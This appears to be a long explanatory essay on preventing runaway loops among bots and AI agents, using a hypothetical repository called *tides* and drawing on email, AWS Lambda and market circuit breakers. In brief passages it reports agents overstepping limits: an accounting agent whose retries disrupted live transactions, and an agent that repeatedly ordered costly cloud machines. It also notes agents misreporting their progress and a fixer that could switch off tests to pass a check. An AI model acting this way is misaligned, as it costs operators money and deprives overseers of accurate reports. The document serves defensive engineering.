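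AWS uses traces to detect loops in Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs in response to events. *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions* (Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande) describes a program that takes orders from one queue and should put the processed orders in another. A mistake in its settings makes it return them to the first queue, so every order starts the program again. Each message carries a fingerprint of the program and a count of how many times the program has run in that chain of events. After about 16 runs, Lambda blocks the next one.

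According to AWS (2026), this detection is now on by default in all its commercial regions. It works only if every service on the path passes the information along. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* lists four services that do and notes that Lambda can't detect a loop that passes through the DynamoDB database. The customer's program also needs a recent version of AWS's software library.

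Some programs repeat on purpose, for example to fetch a long list one page at a time. Their traces look the same as those of an accidental loop, so AWS lets owners turn detection off for a particular program. A false alarm can also affect unrelated work, because Lambda uses the highest count among the messages in a batch and drops the whole batch when that count exceeds 16.

Tracing would be harder in *tides*. An ordinary comment on a GitHub issue doesn't record which earlier comment prompted it, and the bots run on servers owned by different people, who would all have to pass that information along. Bots that run on a timer pose another problem. FrescoBot, for example, responded to the text it found on a page, so there was no message from Mathbot to trace.

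Where traces are available, they can also be used to measure a loop's gain. If 1,000 bot comments caused 950 further bot comments, the gain is about 0.95 and the average chain contains 20 comments. The maintainers would then know that the bots were close to a runaway loop before one occurred.

### Sudden bursts

AWS also recommends alarms for sudden increases in runs and spending, because its traces don't cover every service. Counting events doesn't require knowing their content or causes, so it works even when messages are paraphrased or a loop isn't traced.

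Suppose *tides* rarely gets more than five comments in ten minutes, and its maintainers set an alarm for 30 comments in that time. If each reply takes ten seconds, the helper and the triager would trigger the alarm after about five minutes. Three bots that each answer the other two would trigger it in about 40 seconds.

The same alarm would miss slow loops, such as the release job's or the one between Mathbot and FrescoBot. It would also miss loops like the Amazon price spiral, in which only a value grows.

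Legitimate work, such as Addbot's approved cleanup or an updater's rewrites after a merge, can set off the alarm. A high rate is therefore only weak evidence of a loop, though an alarm can prompt someone to investigate.

Someone who has only part of the data can still notice a burst. The platform can count every comment in *tides*, and the helper's owner can count the helper's own comments. If the helper usually posts twice an hour and suddenly posts 180 times, its owner has a reason to investigate without knowing that the triager exists.

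### Is anything getting done?

The number of failing tests falls every round when a fixer agent is working through twelve broken tests but stays the same when the agent is stuck on an expired password, so a monitor can use the number to tell the two cases apart.

The number of failures can't fall below zero, so it can also be used to limit how many rounds the fixer runs. Suppose the software stops the fixer after five rounds without a new lowest number of failures. If the fixer starts with twelve failures, it can reach a new low at most twelve times, and each new low can take at most five rounds. It must therefore stop within 60 rounds, even if volunteers add more broken tests.

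The rule could still stop useful work. A large repair may break several tests before it fixes any, and the fixer might need more than five rounds to bring the number of failing tests below its previous low. Allowing more rounds would reduce this risk but let a hopeless repair run longer.

A measure of progress can also improve when the work doesn't. The fixer could reduce the number of failures by switching off tests. A monitor would need to check that the same tests were still running, using data from the test system rather than the fixer's report. A monitor that relied on Claudius and Seymour Cash's own list of achievements would have wrongly concluded that they were making excellent progress.

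Many conversations have no obvious number to track. When the helper and the triager answer each other, more comments don't mean that Ana is closer to a correct tide table. The maintainers could count the bots' comments since a person last wrote, but an agent may do hours of useful work without anyone intervening. To judge whether the comments are helping, the monitor would need Ana's original request, and it might still need her to confirm that she got what she asked for.

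## Marking automated actions so that bots can ignore them

The helper and the triager in *tides* wouldn't need a monitor if every bot's comment carried a mark and both bots ignored marked comments. An origin mark is information attached to an action to show that the action was automated, who took it, or which chain of triggers it belongs to. E-mail developers have used such marks for decades because an out-of-office program answers messages much as the helper answers comments.

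### Out-of-office replies

Suppose Ana e-mails Ben just before both go on holiday with automatic replies switched on. Ben's program replies that he is away, Ana's program replies to that reply, and the programs keep answering each other until Ana or Ben returns.

*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) describes the standard way to prevent loops of automatic email replies. An automatic reply should carry a header field named "Auto-Submitted" with the value "auto-replied". A header field is a line of data that mail programs read and people rarely look at. Messages that a program sends on a timer get the value "auto-generated". Programs should not reply automatically to either kind, so the exchange ends after the first automatic reply.

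This works only if one program sets the mark and the other checks for it. If Ben's program is too old to do either, it ignores the mark on Ana's notices and sends its own without one. Moore therefore also recommends that a program not send the same absence notice to the same person more than once in several days, with seven days as the default. Ana's program can follow this rule even if Ben's does not, and the exchange then stops after Ben's second notice.

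Each automatic reply should also go to only one address. This guards against what programmers call "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which one message causes several others and each of those causes several more. A reply with a single recipient is much less likely to push the gain above 1.

Mail servers have a similar problem with bounces, the notices they send when they can't deliver a message. A bounce goes to the return address of the original message. If that address is wrong too, the server that fails to deliver the bounce could send a bounce about the bounce. *SMTP* (Klensin, 2008), the standard for passing mail between servers, prevents this by requiring bounces to have an empty return address and forbidding servers to send a bounce about any message that has one.

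*Tools in the war on mail loops* (Bernstein, 1997) describes how the mail software qmail extends this idea. Qmail ranks messages by type: normal messages come first, then bounces, then double bounces, which tell a local administrator that a bounce has failed. An automatic message must either come later in this order than the message that caused it or have passed through more stages of delivery. Nothing comes after a double bounce, so every chain of messages must end if the number of stages is limited.

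Chat programs got a simpler rule. *Internet Relay Chat* (Kalt, 2000) distinguishes notices from ordinary messages and forbids automatic replies to notices, expressly to avoid loops. If a bot answers a person with a notice, no other bot may answer it, so the chain ends after one reply. Servers may not answer a notice with an error message either. Kalt expected the typical senders of notices to include "automatons", programs controlled by "either an AI or other interactive program".

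### Counting hops

A hop count tracks the number of steps in a chain of triggers so that the chain can be stopped at a set limit. In e-mail, every server that handles a message adds a line beginning with "Received", so a server can count these lines and reject a message that has too many. Klensin calls this method effective, "although rarely optimal", and recommends a limit of at least 100. The limit has to be high because some legitimate messages take as many as 20 hops, according to Bernstein.

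A hop count works badly when each message causes more than one other. Bernstein gives the example of someone who wants every message to reach all three of their e-mail accounts, and so sets each account to forward to the other two. The number of copies doubles with every hop, like the comments of the three bots in *tides*. With a limit of 50 hops, the sender of one message would get 2⁵⁰ bounces, or about 1.1 quadrillion. The limit would end the loop, but only after more messages than any mail system could handle. Bernstein therefore considers hop counting a last resort.

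Qmail's main protection against forwarding loops is the "Delivered-To" field. Each address that forwards a message adds its name to this field, and refuses any message that already lists it there. In the example with three accounts, this reduces the quadrillion bounces to six, provided that at least two of the three servers support the field. If only one does, the other two keep forwarding messages to each other until the messages reach the hop limit, though the total still falls to a few hundred.

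Hop counts can also lead a server to reject a message that is no longer in a loop. *More intelligent mail loop detection* (Youngman, 2007) describes messages that had looped inside another server, gaining a "Received" line each time. When they eventually got out, Youngman's server rejected them because they had so many "Received" lines. Youngman asked whether the server could instead check if it had received the same message before, as qmail does.

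### What platforms do now

In GitHub's guard against recursive workflows, the default key serves as the mark. GitHub currently makes two exceptions to the rule that events caused with this key start no new runs:

- A job can ask for another run explicitly, through a "dispatch" event, and such requests always work.
- When a job opens, updates or reopens a pull request, the resulting runs wait until someone with write access approves them.

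The documentation for the self-hosted edition lists only the dispatch exception, so on those servers the second case may start nothing.

The guard stops commits made with the default key from starting the CI job, so without the exception for pull requests, the fixer's repairs in *tides* would go untested if it used that key. The exception lets a volunteer start the tests with a click. A chain of twelve repairs takes twelve clicks, and a team that gets tired of clicking can give the fixer a different key, which removes the guard. A workflow that dispatches itself can loop even with the default key. The guard also covers only workflows, so it doesn't affect bots like the helper that run on their owners' servers.

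Anthropic's GitHub integration for Claude Code rejects most runs triggered by bots, and it has two other guards. In interactive mode, Claude responds only when somebody writes "@claude", which most bots have no reason to do. The standard review workflow skips any pull request that Claude has already commented on. Like "Delivered-To", this stops the same thing from being handled twice, but presumably it also stops Claude from reviewing a revised version.

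AWS's Lambda service detects loops by counting hops, with a limit of about 16. According to AWS, the count travels in a part of the trace called "lineage". When the feature launched in July 2023, it covered only loops through two messaging services (AWS, 2023). AWS has since added file storage and a service that routes events.

Blocking a run doesn't remove the message that caused it. The queue keeps resending the message to Lambda, which blocks it each time, until the queue reaches its retry limit and moves the message to a second queue for failures. AWS warns developers not to let that second queue start the same program, because this would create another loop. AWS's notifications can take up to three and a half hours to arrive, too late for a person to stop a fast loop. Loop detection also stops loops that people created on purpose. *Recursive Loop error stopping lambda execution*, a thread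 on AWS's help forum, describes a deliberate loop that kept stopping at the 16th round. The user was advised to use a service designed for repeated steps or to turn the detection off.

### Three rules for *tides*

The maintainers of *tides* could make it a rule that each bot ignores its own actions, the actions of all bots, or any action with a hop count of 5. A person's action has a hop count of 0, and a bot's action has a count one higher than the action that triggered it. The table shows what would happen if every bot followed the same rule.

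| Situation | Ignore yourself | Ignore all bots | Stop at five hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The helper would answer its own comments | 1 comment | 1 comment | 5 comments |
| The helper and the triager answer Ana | Endless | 2 comments | 10 comments |
| The translator joins them | Endless, doubling every round | 3 comments | 93 comments |
| The fixer has twelve broken tests to repair, one per round | 12 repairs | No repairs | 2 repairs |
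| The reviewer looks at the updater's pull request | Reviewed | Not reviewed | Reviewed |

Ignoring all bots stops every loop in the table, but it also blocks the fixer, which has to respond to the CI job. A project that tests changes to the Linux kernel had a similar problem. Its AI code reviews depended on runs triggered by bots, which worked only because a bug in one mode of Claude Code's integration let them through. When the developers fixed the bug in January 2026, the reviews broke. According to a commit message on the page for the repair, *fix*, the project had "unknowingly relied on the bug". The project solved the problem by listing the bots it wanted to allow.

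A list of exceptions is often a good compromise. If the reviewer ignores every bot except the updater, it can review the updater's pull requests. This can't start a loop between the two as long as the updater doesn't respond to reviews, which the maintainers can check with a trigger graph. The maintainers need to recheck the list whenever a bot on it changes. For example, if the updater's developers make it respond to reviews, the exception makes a loop possible.

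The hop limit allows some useful chains, but one number can't suit every bot. The fixer would need a limit of 25 to repair all twelve tests and confirm the last repair. That limit would let the three comment bots post about 100 million comments. Separate limits for comments and repairs would help, unless the fixer also posts a comment with every repair.

The table assumes that every bot cooperates. If only the helper ignores other bots, its loop with the triager still ends after three comments. But any two bots that don't follow the rule can keep a loop going, so in a thread with more bots, all but one have to follow it. GitHub identifies the accounts of registered bots, so the helper can recognise them even if their developers never thought about loops, whereas Ana's mail program depends on Ben's to set the mark.

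### How marks get lost

Programs that rewrite messages can remove a mark. Bernstein reported that some mail software added the server's name to the empty return address on a bounce, so other servers no longer recognised the message as a bounce. Qmail discards mail sent to these altered addresses too. Language-model agents constantly rewrite text, and if an agent in *tides* opens a new issue to summarise a long thread of marked comments, the summary may well leave out a mark that was a line at the bottom of each comment. Text can also carry a mark by mistake, for example when a person quotes a bot's comment in full. Moore therefore advises that software should not treat the word "Auto:" in a subject line, which is there to help people, as proof that a message is automatic. Programs should use the header field instead.

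Marking actions by account type fails when a bot uses a person's account. Claude Code answered its own replies because it posted them under its user's name, so a check for bot accounts would not have stopped it. Such a check can also reject a run that couldn't be part of a loop of replies. GitHub attributes a scheduled run to a user, usually the one who last changed the schedule. If that user is a bot, Anthropic's integration rejects the run as bot activity, even though a timer started it.

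One bot can also have several identities. Suppose the helper posts comments from its own account but opens issues through a workflow, which uses GitHub's general account for automation. If its self-check looks only for its own account name, it will answer its own issues. Qmail avoids this problem because each forwarding address always adds exactly the same text to "Delivered-To".

Hop counts have a more basic weakness, because a reply is usually a new message with a new counter. Ana's and Ben's absence notices could go back and forth for ever without reaching 100 "Received" lines, since each notice starts with none. The count also restarts when a server bounces a message, as one mail administrator complained. In reply, Suter (2005, *Detect mail loops in mimedefang*) agreed that a loop could in theory escape detection but thought the ordinary hop limit was enough in practice. That may be true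 of forwarding, but for replies e-mail relies on the "Auto-Submitted" field and the empty return address.

An earlier draft of "Auto-Submitted" at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, included a loop count that went up with each automatic response, so that the recipient's program could decide when to stop. Moore's final version dropped the counter, and programs following it should not answer automatic messages. This rule is easier to implement correctly, but it gives two programs no standard way to have a short, useful exchange.

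Internet services other than e-mail can have the same fault. In 2024 security researchers found that some widely used services respond to an error message with another error message. An attacker can make two such servers exchange errors indefinitely by sending one of them a single forged message. Every internet packet carries a counter that limits how many times routers can forward it, but each error message is a new packet with a full counter. Lambda's count doesn't restart, because AWS's software library copies it from the incoming event to the outgoing one.

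### Identifiers for agents

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give agents identifiers that other programs could check. Some would extend the systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another. An agent would then carry a signed record of which agent it is, whom it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. In early 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, began an initiative on standards for AI agents, which includes work on how organisations should identify agents and control their access.

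These proposals mainly address security and accountability, but they would also solve some of the problems with marks. If GitHub displayed an agent's identifier separately from the user's name, Claude Code could ignore its own replies and still act on the user's comments. An identifier shared by all of the helper's accounts would make its self-check reliable. The identifier would also remain when an agent rewrites a message, because it would be attached to the login rather than the text.

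Return addresses on e-mail are easy to fake, as Moore points out. Signatures would make marks harder to forge, but they wouldn't make anyone use the marks. A developer who gives an agent a personal key today could do the same under a new standard, and the agent's actions would look like the key owner's. Bernstein expected that mail loops would never be eliminated, because somebody else's server can undo any defence. Agents that don't identify themselves cause the same problem in open repositories.

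A record of delegation would also miss the loop between the helper and the triager. It traces authority, for example from a volunteer to an agent and from that agent to a second one. But the triager never delegated anything to the helper. It posted a question that the helper happened to respond to. Both bots could have flawless records leading back to their owners, and those records still wouldn't link one comment to the next.

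Stopping the loop would also require a chain number and a hop count on each comment. GitHub could supply these without relying on the bots' developers. It could attach a code to every event it sends to a bot and require the bot to return the code with its response. If a bot lost the code, GitHub would refuse its post rather than let the bot accidentally start a new chain.

Even then, it isn't always clear which count a reply should inherit. Suppose the bots in a thread have reached the limit of five hops, and Ana asks a new question. The helper will ignore her if it takes the highest count in the thread, as Lambda does with a batch of messages, but it will answer if it takes the count of the comment that triggered it. An agent that runs on a timer has no triggering comment, so it would have to use the highest count or start again from zero. Two such agents that started from zero could correct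 each other for years, as Mathbot and FrescoBot did.

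## Caps, backoff and budgets

A limit on how much bots may do can work even when nobody knows which action triggered which. If GitHub refused every comment in a thread after the fiftieth, the helper and the triager in *tides* would stop at fifty, with or without origin marks. Such limits change a loop's gain, the delay between its rounds, or its total length, but a limit that changes only the delay leaves the loop running.

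### A weekend with nobody watching

Suppose the helper and the triager now run on language models. At 8 p.m. on a Friday they start answering each other, with one message every ten seconds, each costing 5 cents. The maintainers return at 8 a.m. on Monday, 60 hours later. For the table, suppose also that the bots save any message a limit holds back and send it as soon as they can.

| Limit | What it changes | Messages | Cost | On Monday morning |
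|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 21,600 | $1,080 | Still running |
| 60 messages an hour | Delay | 3,600 | $180 | Still running |
| Waits that double, up to an hour | Delay | 67 | $3.35 | One message an hour |
| Waits that double without a maximum | Delay | 14 | $0.70 | Next message due on Tuesday |
| 50 messages per thread | Total length | 50 | $2.50 | Over since Friday |
| $20 a day for both bots | Length per day | 1,600 | $80 | Paused until midnight |

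The rate limit saves $900, but each message still causes one more, so the gain is still 1. The loop still costs $72 a day, and after 15 days it will have cost as much as the unlimited loop did in one weekend. A rate limit mainly gives people more time to notice the loop. It is more valuable when the translator joins the loop and raises the gain to 2, because the thread still grows by only 60 messages an hour.

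A platform can also slow a loop by delaying its responses. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* calls this "tarpitting". If GitHub took ten minutes to accept each comment, the two bots would post about 360 comments over the weekend.

The daily budget runs out after 400 messages, a little over an hour into the loop. But it renews at midnight, so over 60 hours the bots spend the budgets for Friday, Saturday, Sunday and Monday. A single $20 budget that didn't renew would have ended the loop on Friday evening. Some budgets renew as soon as they run out. Fortune (2026) describes an executive whose account for AI sessions bought another $1,000 of credit each time this happened, which he didn't notice until he saw the total.

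### Waiting longer each time

Exponential backoff multiplies the wait after each failed attempt. Encore (2023) gives the example of a program that first waits one second and then doubles the wait every time, so the tenth wait lasts more than eight and a half minutes. Google's web library for Java starts at half a second and multiplies by 1.5, so its tenth wait lasts about 19 seconds.

Programs that fail together also need a random delay, known as jitter. If a server drops 1,000 connections at once and every program follows the same doubling schedule, all 1,000 try to reconnect after one second, again after three and again after seven. Each wave may overload the server. If each program instead picks a random wait between zero and the scheduled one, the attempts spread out. Each round has the same number of attempts, but fewer fail, which lowers the gain of the next round. In 2018 USENIX, an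 association for computing professionals, published slides from a talk whose summary gives "Jitter everything!" as its first piece of advice.

Ordinary backoff would not have saved any money over the weekend, because it starts when a request fails, and all the comments from the helper and the triager succeeded. The bots in the table instead wait longer after every reply in the same thread and go back to ten seconds when a person writes. Ana would hardly notice the delay, since her own comments reset it.

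Even this rule can fail if the gain is above 1. Suppose the translator joins the thread, and the wait before each reply doubles with every round of the chain. The number of messages doubles too. The fourteenth round arrives on Sunday afternoon with 16,384 messages, bringing the total to 32,766 and the cost to about $1,640, more than the two bots would have spent with no limit. A safer rule would lengthen each bot's wait after every comment it posts in the thread, whichever chain the comment belongs to. Each bot would then post only about 14 times.

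### Retry budgets

A retry budget limits the gain directly. In an example from the USENIX slides, a program allows at most 10% of its outgoing requests to be retries. Each request then leads to at most 0.1 retries on average, so an original request leads to an average of at most 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11, requests in total, even if every request fails.

The difference is much larger when several layers retry. An engineer's account on DZone describes a partial outage in which one click led to as many as 27 calls to a slow inventory service. With a 10% retry budget in each of three layers, one click could cause at most 1.11³, or about 1.4, calls. By the safety margin that Huang and colleagues derived for such failures, the inventory service would then be safe up to about 73% of its capacity, compared with under 4% at 27 calls per click.

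The budget also blocks some useful retries. If a small fault makes 20% of first attempts fail, a 10% budget lets the program retry only a little more than half of them. A program that sends five requests a day would never get a retry, so it also needs a small fixed allowance. The 10% in the slides is an illustration, and the right percentage depends on how often requests fail for harmless reasons.

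No percentage limit on retries would stop the helper and the triager, because their comments aren't retries. The maintainers could instead let a bot address at most 10% of its comments to other bots, but it would have to recognise which accounts are bots.

### Closed, open and half-open

Software engineers also use the name "circuit breaker" for one particular design, a switch between a program and a service that it calls. The switch has three states:

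- **Closed:** Requests go through, and the breaker counts failures. If there are too many, for example five in a row, it opens.
- **Open:** The breaker refuses every request immediately, without contacting the service. After a set time, for example 30 seconds, it becomes half-open.
- **Half-open:** The breaker lets one trial request through. If the trial succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again for another 30 seconds.

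As with electrical breakers, "closed" is the normal state. If a service is down for an hour, a program that sends it ten requests a second will make 36,000 failed requests without a breaker, but only about 125 with the settings above. While the breaker is open, the gain of the retry loop is 0, which gives an overloaded server a chance to clear its backlog.

A breaker can also cut off parts of a service that still work. If a database has ten sections and one fails, a breaker that counts all failures together may block requests to the other nine. If a thousand programs open their breakers at the same moment, they will all send their trial requests at once 30 seconds later, so breakers need random delays too.

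This design would suit the fixer in *tides*, which couldn't tell a difficult repair from an expired password, because nobody has to decide in advance whether a failure is hopeless. The breaker opens after ten failed repairs, then allows one attempt a day. If an attempt costs $1, an expired password then costs $1 a day until a volunteer renews it, after which the next attempt succeeds and the fixer returns to normal.

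Like backoff, a circuit breaker that counts failures would not stop the helper and the triager from replying to each other all weekend. It would need to trip on a different condition, such as twenty bot comments in a row.

### Counts that start again from zero

Most software for building agents already has turn limits. As Hou and colleagues note, LangChain and CrewAI let developers cap the number of iterations, and OpenAI's kit stops a run with an error when it exceeds its maximum number of turns. LangChain's documentation warns that switching its limit off may cause an infinite loop.

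These limits usually apply to a single run. In *tides*, every new comment starts a new run, in which the helper reads the thread, posts an answer and finishes, perhaps in two turns. With a limit of 20 turns per run, the helper and the triager would still each complete 10,800 runs over the weekend, and the bill would still be $1,080. The limit doesn't stop the loop, because the loop passes through the GitHub thread and each run is only one step of it.

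The count therefore has to persist between runs. The helper could save it in a database or count its own comments in the thread, and reset it only when a person comments. If the helper stops after 25 comments, its exchange with the triager ends at about 50, even if the triager has no limit. But if the translator is also in the thread, it and the triager would continue without the helper. A cap on the whole group requires counting every bot's comments, which usually falls to the platform or a maintainer.

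A cap per thread may also be too narrow. AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II made 396 reverts on 15 Wikipedia pages, an average of about 26 a page. A limit of 30 reverts per page might not have stopped them on most of those pages, but a limit of 30 between the two bots across all pages would have prevented most of the reverts.

ClueBot NG, which reverts vandalism on the English Wikipedia, has a narrow cap that persists from one run to the next. Its documentation describes a one-revert rule, under which it normally reverts the same user on the same page only once a day. If another bot kept restoring its edit, ClueBot NG would not revert it again until the next day. The two bots would make about eight reverts in four days, compared with the 41 that AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II made on a single article in that time.

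Because the allowance renews every day, the rule slows a loop without ending it. It would have made no difference to Mathbot and FrescoBot, which took about six weeks per round. The rule also lets a persistent vandal's second edit stand until a person or another bot removes it. This is a reasonable tradeoff, because a user who restores an edit may have a good reason, and a person can judge that better than the bot.

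Wikipedia's edit warring policy applies the three-revert rule per person, so reverts from all of an editor's accounts count together. A cap on bots needs the same provision. Otherwise, the helper could get a second allowance by opening issues from another account.

### Fifteen thousand calls in under an hour

An accounting agent at a global financial-services provider ran up a bill of about $50,000 in under an hour. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultants. Churchill (2026) recounts the details in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

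The company had assigned the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger, with permission to read and change its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a damaged marker for missing data), and its tool for formatting the record failed. With no attacker involved, the agent kept trying to correct the record. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 expensive calls to outside services, and it also disrupted live transactions.

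This loop involved only one agent, which retried after each failed attempt. Ignoring other bots would not have helped, but a limit on calls or spending would have stopped it, just as it stops a loop between two agents.

The calls cost about $3.30 each on average, so a cap of 50 calls would have allowed a loss of about $167, compared with $2.50 for the helper and the triager. Google's *Handling Overload* similarly notes that requests to a server can differ vastly in the resources they use. A cap on calls is easy to enforce, but owners who care about the bill also need a cap on spending.

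Churchill argues that the company needed a spending ceiling that halts the agent rather than a dashboard that reports what it has spent. The speed of the loop supports this. At more than four calls a second, the agent would have reached a $500 ceiling in about 36 seconds, after some 150 calls. If an alert had gone out at that moment and somebody had taken 15 minutes to read it, understand it and switch the agent off, the bill would have been about $13,000. That is still much less than $50,000, so an alert has some value if it arrives on time and somebody is on duty.

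### Late bills

Spending alerts often arrive late. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), AWS's billing data can be up to 24 hours old. AWS's budget tool uses the same data, so even an automatic halt may come a day late.

InfoQ describes an agent whose operator asked it to scan DN42, a hobbyists' computer network. The agent had full access to an AWS account and decided that it needed five very large machines. It submitted its order repeatedly, and each submission duplicated the equipment it already had. The operator found out a day later from a card charge of $6,531.30, which AWS eventually reduced to $1,894. The hobbyists estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

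AWS records the start of a new machine within minutes, so an alarm on that event could have caught the agent much sooner. Allowing the account to start only small machines would have been better still, because each repeat would have cost little and the operator would not have had to notice the problem quickly.

Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes two options for customers creating a budget, "Alerts only" or a cap that pauses the service. Capped budgets also send e-mails at 50%, 80% and 100% of the amount. The cap generally uses estimated costs at list prices so that it can act before the final bill is ready. Google warns that enforcement still isn't instantaneous and that customers must pay for any excess. Requests that have already started run to completion.

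Such delays can be expensive. The Tom's Hardware article *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that an attacker with an exposed key made more than 60,000 requests overnight and went far past a $1,400 spending cap. A feedback loop between agents can send requests as fast as this attacker did.

Even a check inside the agent's own software can come too late. *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?* (Bartak, 2026) describes a small test in which a one-cent ceiling stopped two runs only after their estimated use had reached 48 and 40 cents, because the software checked after the spending had happened. If the overshoot stays this size under a larger ceiling, it hardly matters, since 47 cents is less than 1% of $50. Overshoot matters more when many agents share a budget. If $1 is left and ten agents check the balance at the same moment, each finds enough for a 90-cent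 call, and together they spend $9.

This is a race, like the labeller's three welcome messages, and the usual remedy is a reservation. Before each call, the software sets aside the most the call could cost, and afterwards it returns whatever the agent didn't use. The first agent reserves 90 cents and the other nine wait. Bartak's test protocol described its check as a reservation, but the records showed it wasn't, so owners should test a ceiling with a tiny amount before relying on it.

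### Work cut short

Any cap low enough to stop a loop early will also stop some useful work, such as repairs the fixer would have managed in a few more attempts. To choose a sensible cap, owners need to know how long successful tasks usually take, and a cap that suits the fixer may be far too low for an agent rewriting the whole program.

Caps can also leave a task half done. Suppose the updater changes the version of the date library and reaches its limit before it has adapted the code. The tests fail and trigger the fixer, so a limit on one agent has created work for another. The accounting agent could have done worse damage if a ceiling had stopped it after it subtracted an amount from one account but before it added the amount to another. Databases can treat two such changes as a unit, so that either both take effect or neither does. For other work, the software can check the budget only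 at points where it is safe to stop, and hold back enough money to reach the next one.

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues with a failing search tool, a rule enforced by the surrounding software worked better than telling the agent how much of its budget was left and letting it wrap up. This is some of the best evidence for hard limits on agents, though it comes from short question-answering tasks with a single agent.

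A shared limit creates a different problem, because one bot can use it up. If GitHub allowed 60 bot comments an hour across the *tides* repository, the helper and the triager would take nearly all of them, and the reviewer's comments would wait behind theirs. The maintainers could divide the allowance among their seven bots, but then each would get only eight or nine an hour. The reviewer might need thirty on the day before a release while the other bots had nothing to do.

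Google Cloud's spend caps involve the same trade-off on a larger scale. Each cap covers one service in one project for a calendar month. If a loop reaches the cap on the third day, every program in the project loses access to that service for the rest of the month unless somebody lifts the cap. InfoQ recommends giving each agent's work its own AWS account, and separate Google Cloud projects would limit the damage in the same way.

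The service restarts automatically on the first of the next month, and any bots still waiting to message each other can continue. Lifting the cap early is riskier because it will not trigger again that month unless somebody raises the amount. If a maintainer lifts it without finding the loop, the loop can run with no cap to stop it.

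## Pausing the whole environment

A cap protects only the agent or service that somebody thought to limit. The maintainers of *tides* could instead freeze the whole repository for a few minutes whenever activity looks dangerous, without finding out which bots are responsible. Exchanges have paused entire markets since the 1980s. Economists who measured what happened before and after these pauses found mixed results, and markets have some advantages that a repository lacks.

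### Five seconds in Chicago

A mechanism called Stop Logic paused E-mini trading at 2:45:28 p.m. on 6 May 2010, near the end of the flash crash. It guards against chains of stop-loss orders, in which one batch of sales lowers the price enough to release the next. If the released orders would move the E-mini's price by more than six points, the exchange pauses trading before executing them.

At 2:40 the E-mini stood at 1,113. According to the preliminary report by the CFTC and SEC, several traders sold 1,100 contracts within half a second at 2:45:27, and the price dropped 12.75 points to 1,056. The gap between the best buy and sell offers, normally a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points. Stop Logic then paused trading for five seconds.

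During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. The pause would have continued for another five seconds if the waiting orders had not allowed a trade within six points of the last one. Enough buyers arrived, 1,753 contracts traded at 1,056.75, and the price began to rise. By 2:55 it had returned to its pre-crash level, according to Aldrich and colleagues.

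Some of the most active traders stopped trading within seconds of the pause and stayed away for a while. FIA, a futures industry association, reported that the gap between the best offers to buy and sell took about five minutes to return to normal, and that the order book remained much thinner than before.

CME Group, which runs the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues think the late trade reports may also have played a part, and that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient. Nobody knows what the price would have done without the pause, so one crash isn't enough to settle the question. A joint committee advising the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after a big news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

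The pause also covered only futures. Individual shares kept trading, and some, such as Accenture, reached their strangest prices minutes later. The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trade in a falling share, but other exchanges kept trading at full speed. Some people told the regulators that this difference made prices fall further, because orders went to exchanges with fewer buyers. Others thought the slowdown had given buyers time to arrive, and the preliminary report did not settle the dispute.

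### Halts across all exchanges

US stock exchanges now share two kinds of circuit breaker. One stops the whole market when the S&P 500 index falls by a set percentage from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% halts trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% halts it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

Regulators introduced the first version of the circuit breaker after the crash of October 1987 and have changed its thresholds several times. Vereckey writes in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that it halted trading only once from 1988 to the beginning of 2020, in October 1997. It did not trigger during the flash crash, although today's 7% threshold would probably have halted trading that afternoon. In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the breaker halted trading four times in ten days.

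The other kind applies to one company's shares. For a large company, the rules set a band from 5% below to 5% above the share's average price over the last five minutes. If the average is $25.00, nobody can trade the share below $23.75 or above $26.25. When the best offer to sell drops to the lower edge, or the best offer to buy rises to the upper edge, the share enters a "limit state". If traders don't accept or cancel that offer within 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. Bands for smaller companies and cheap shares are wider.

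The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counted 97,195 limit states that year, 29% more than in 2024. About 11% of them led to a pause. There were 10,763 pauses, or about 43 per trading day, up 22% from 2024. The committee, whose members represent the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, concluded that the bands needed no adjustment.

These counts don't show whether the pauses help, but price movements afterwards provide some evidence. A share that fell because buyers were briefly missing should recover after the pause, while one that fell because of bad news about the company should stay low or keep falling. For January to April 2020, Moise, in *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis*, found reversals in 76% of cases among larger companies' shares and 79% among the rest. Most pauses therefore seem to have interrupted falls caused by a brief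 lack of buyers, which a pause might be able to fix.

But the prices might have bounced back anyway. Moise also found that trading costs were higher when a share had paused than when it had only touched its band. The pause may have raised these costs, or the shares that paused may have been in more trouble to begin with. The pauses also had a side effect on the index fund SPY, which keeps trading when some of its shares pause. SPY's price jumped around more on days with more pauses, even after Moise allowed for how nervous investors were in general.

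### Racing the halt

A breaker can also create a feedback loop, called the magnet effect, that makes a fall worse before the breaker trips. Investors can't sell during a halt, even if bad news arrives, so some sell while they still can. Their sales bring the halt closer, which gives others more reason to sell.

Suppose that a 1% fall normally prompts sales that lower the price by another 0.5%. The gain is 0.5, so 1% of bad news produces a total fall of 2%. A market that is already down 4.5% ends the day down 6.5%, just short of the first US threshold of 7%. If fear of a halt raises the gain to 0.8, the same news would produce a fall of 5%, and the market would reach the threshold before that fall was complete.

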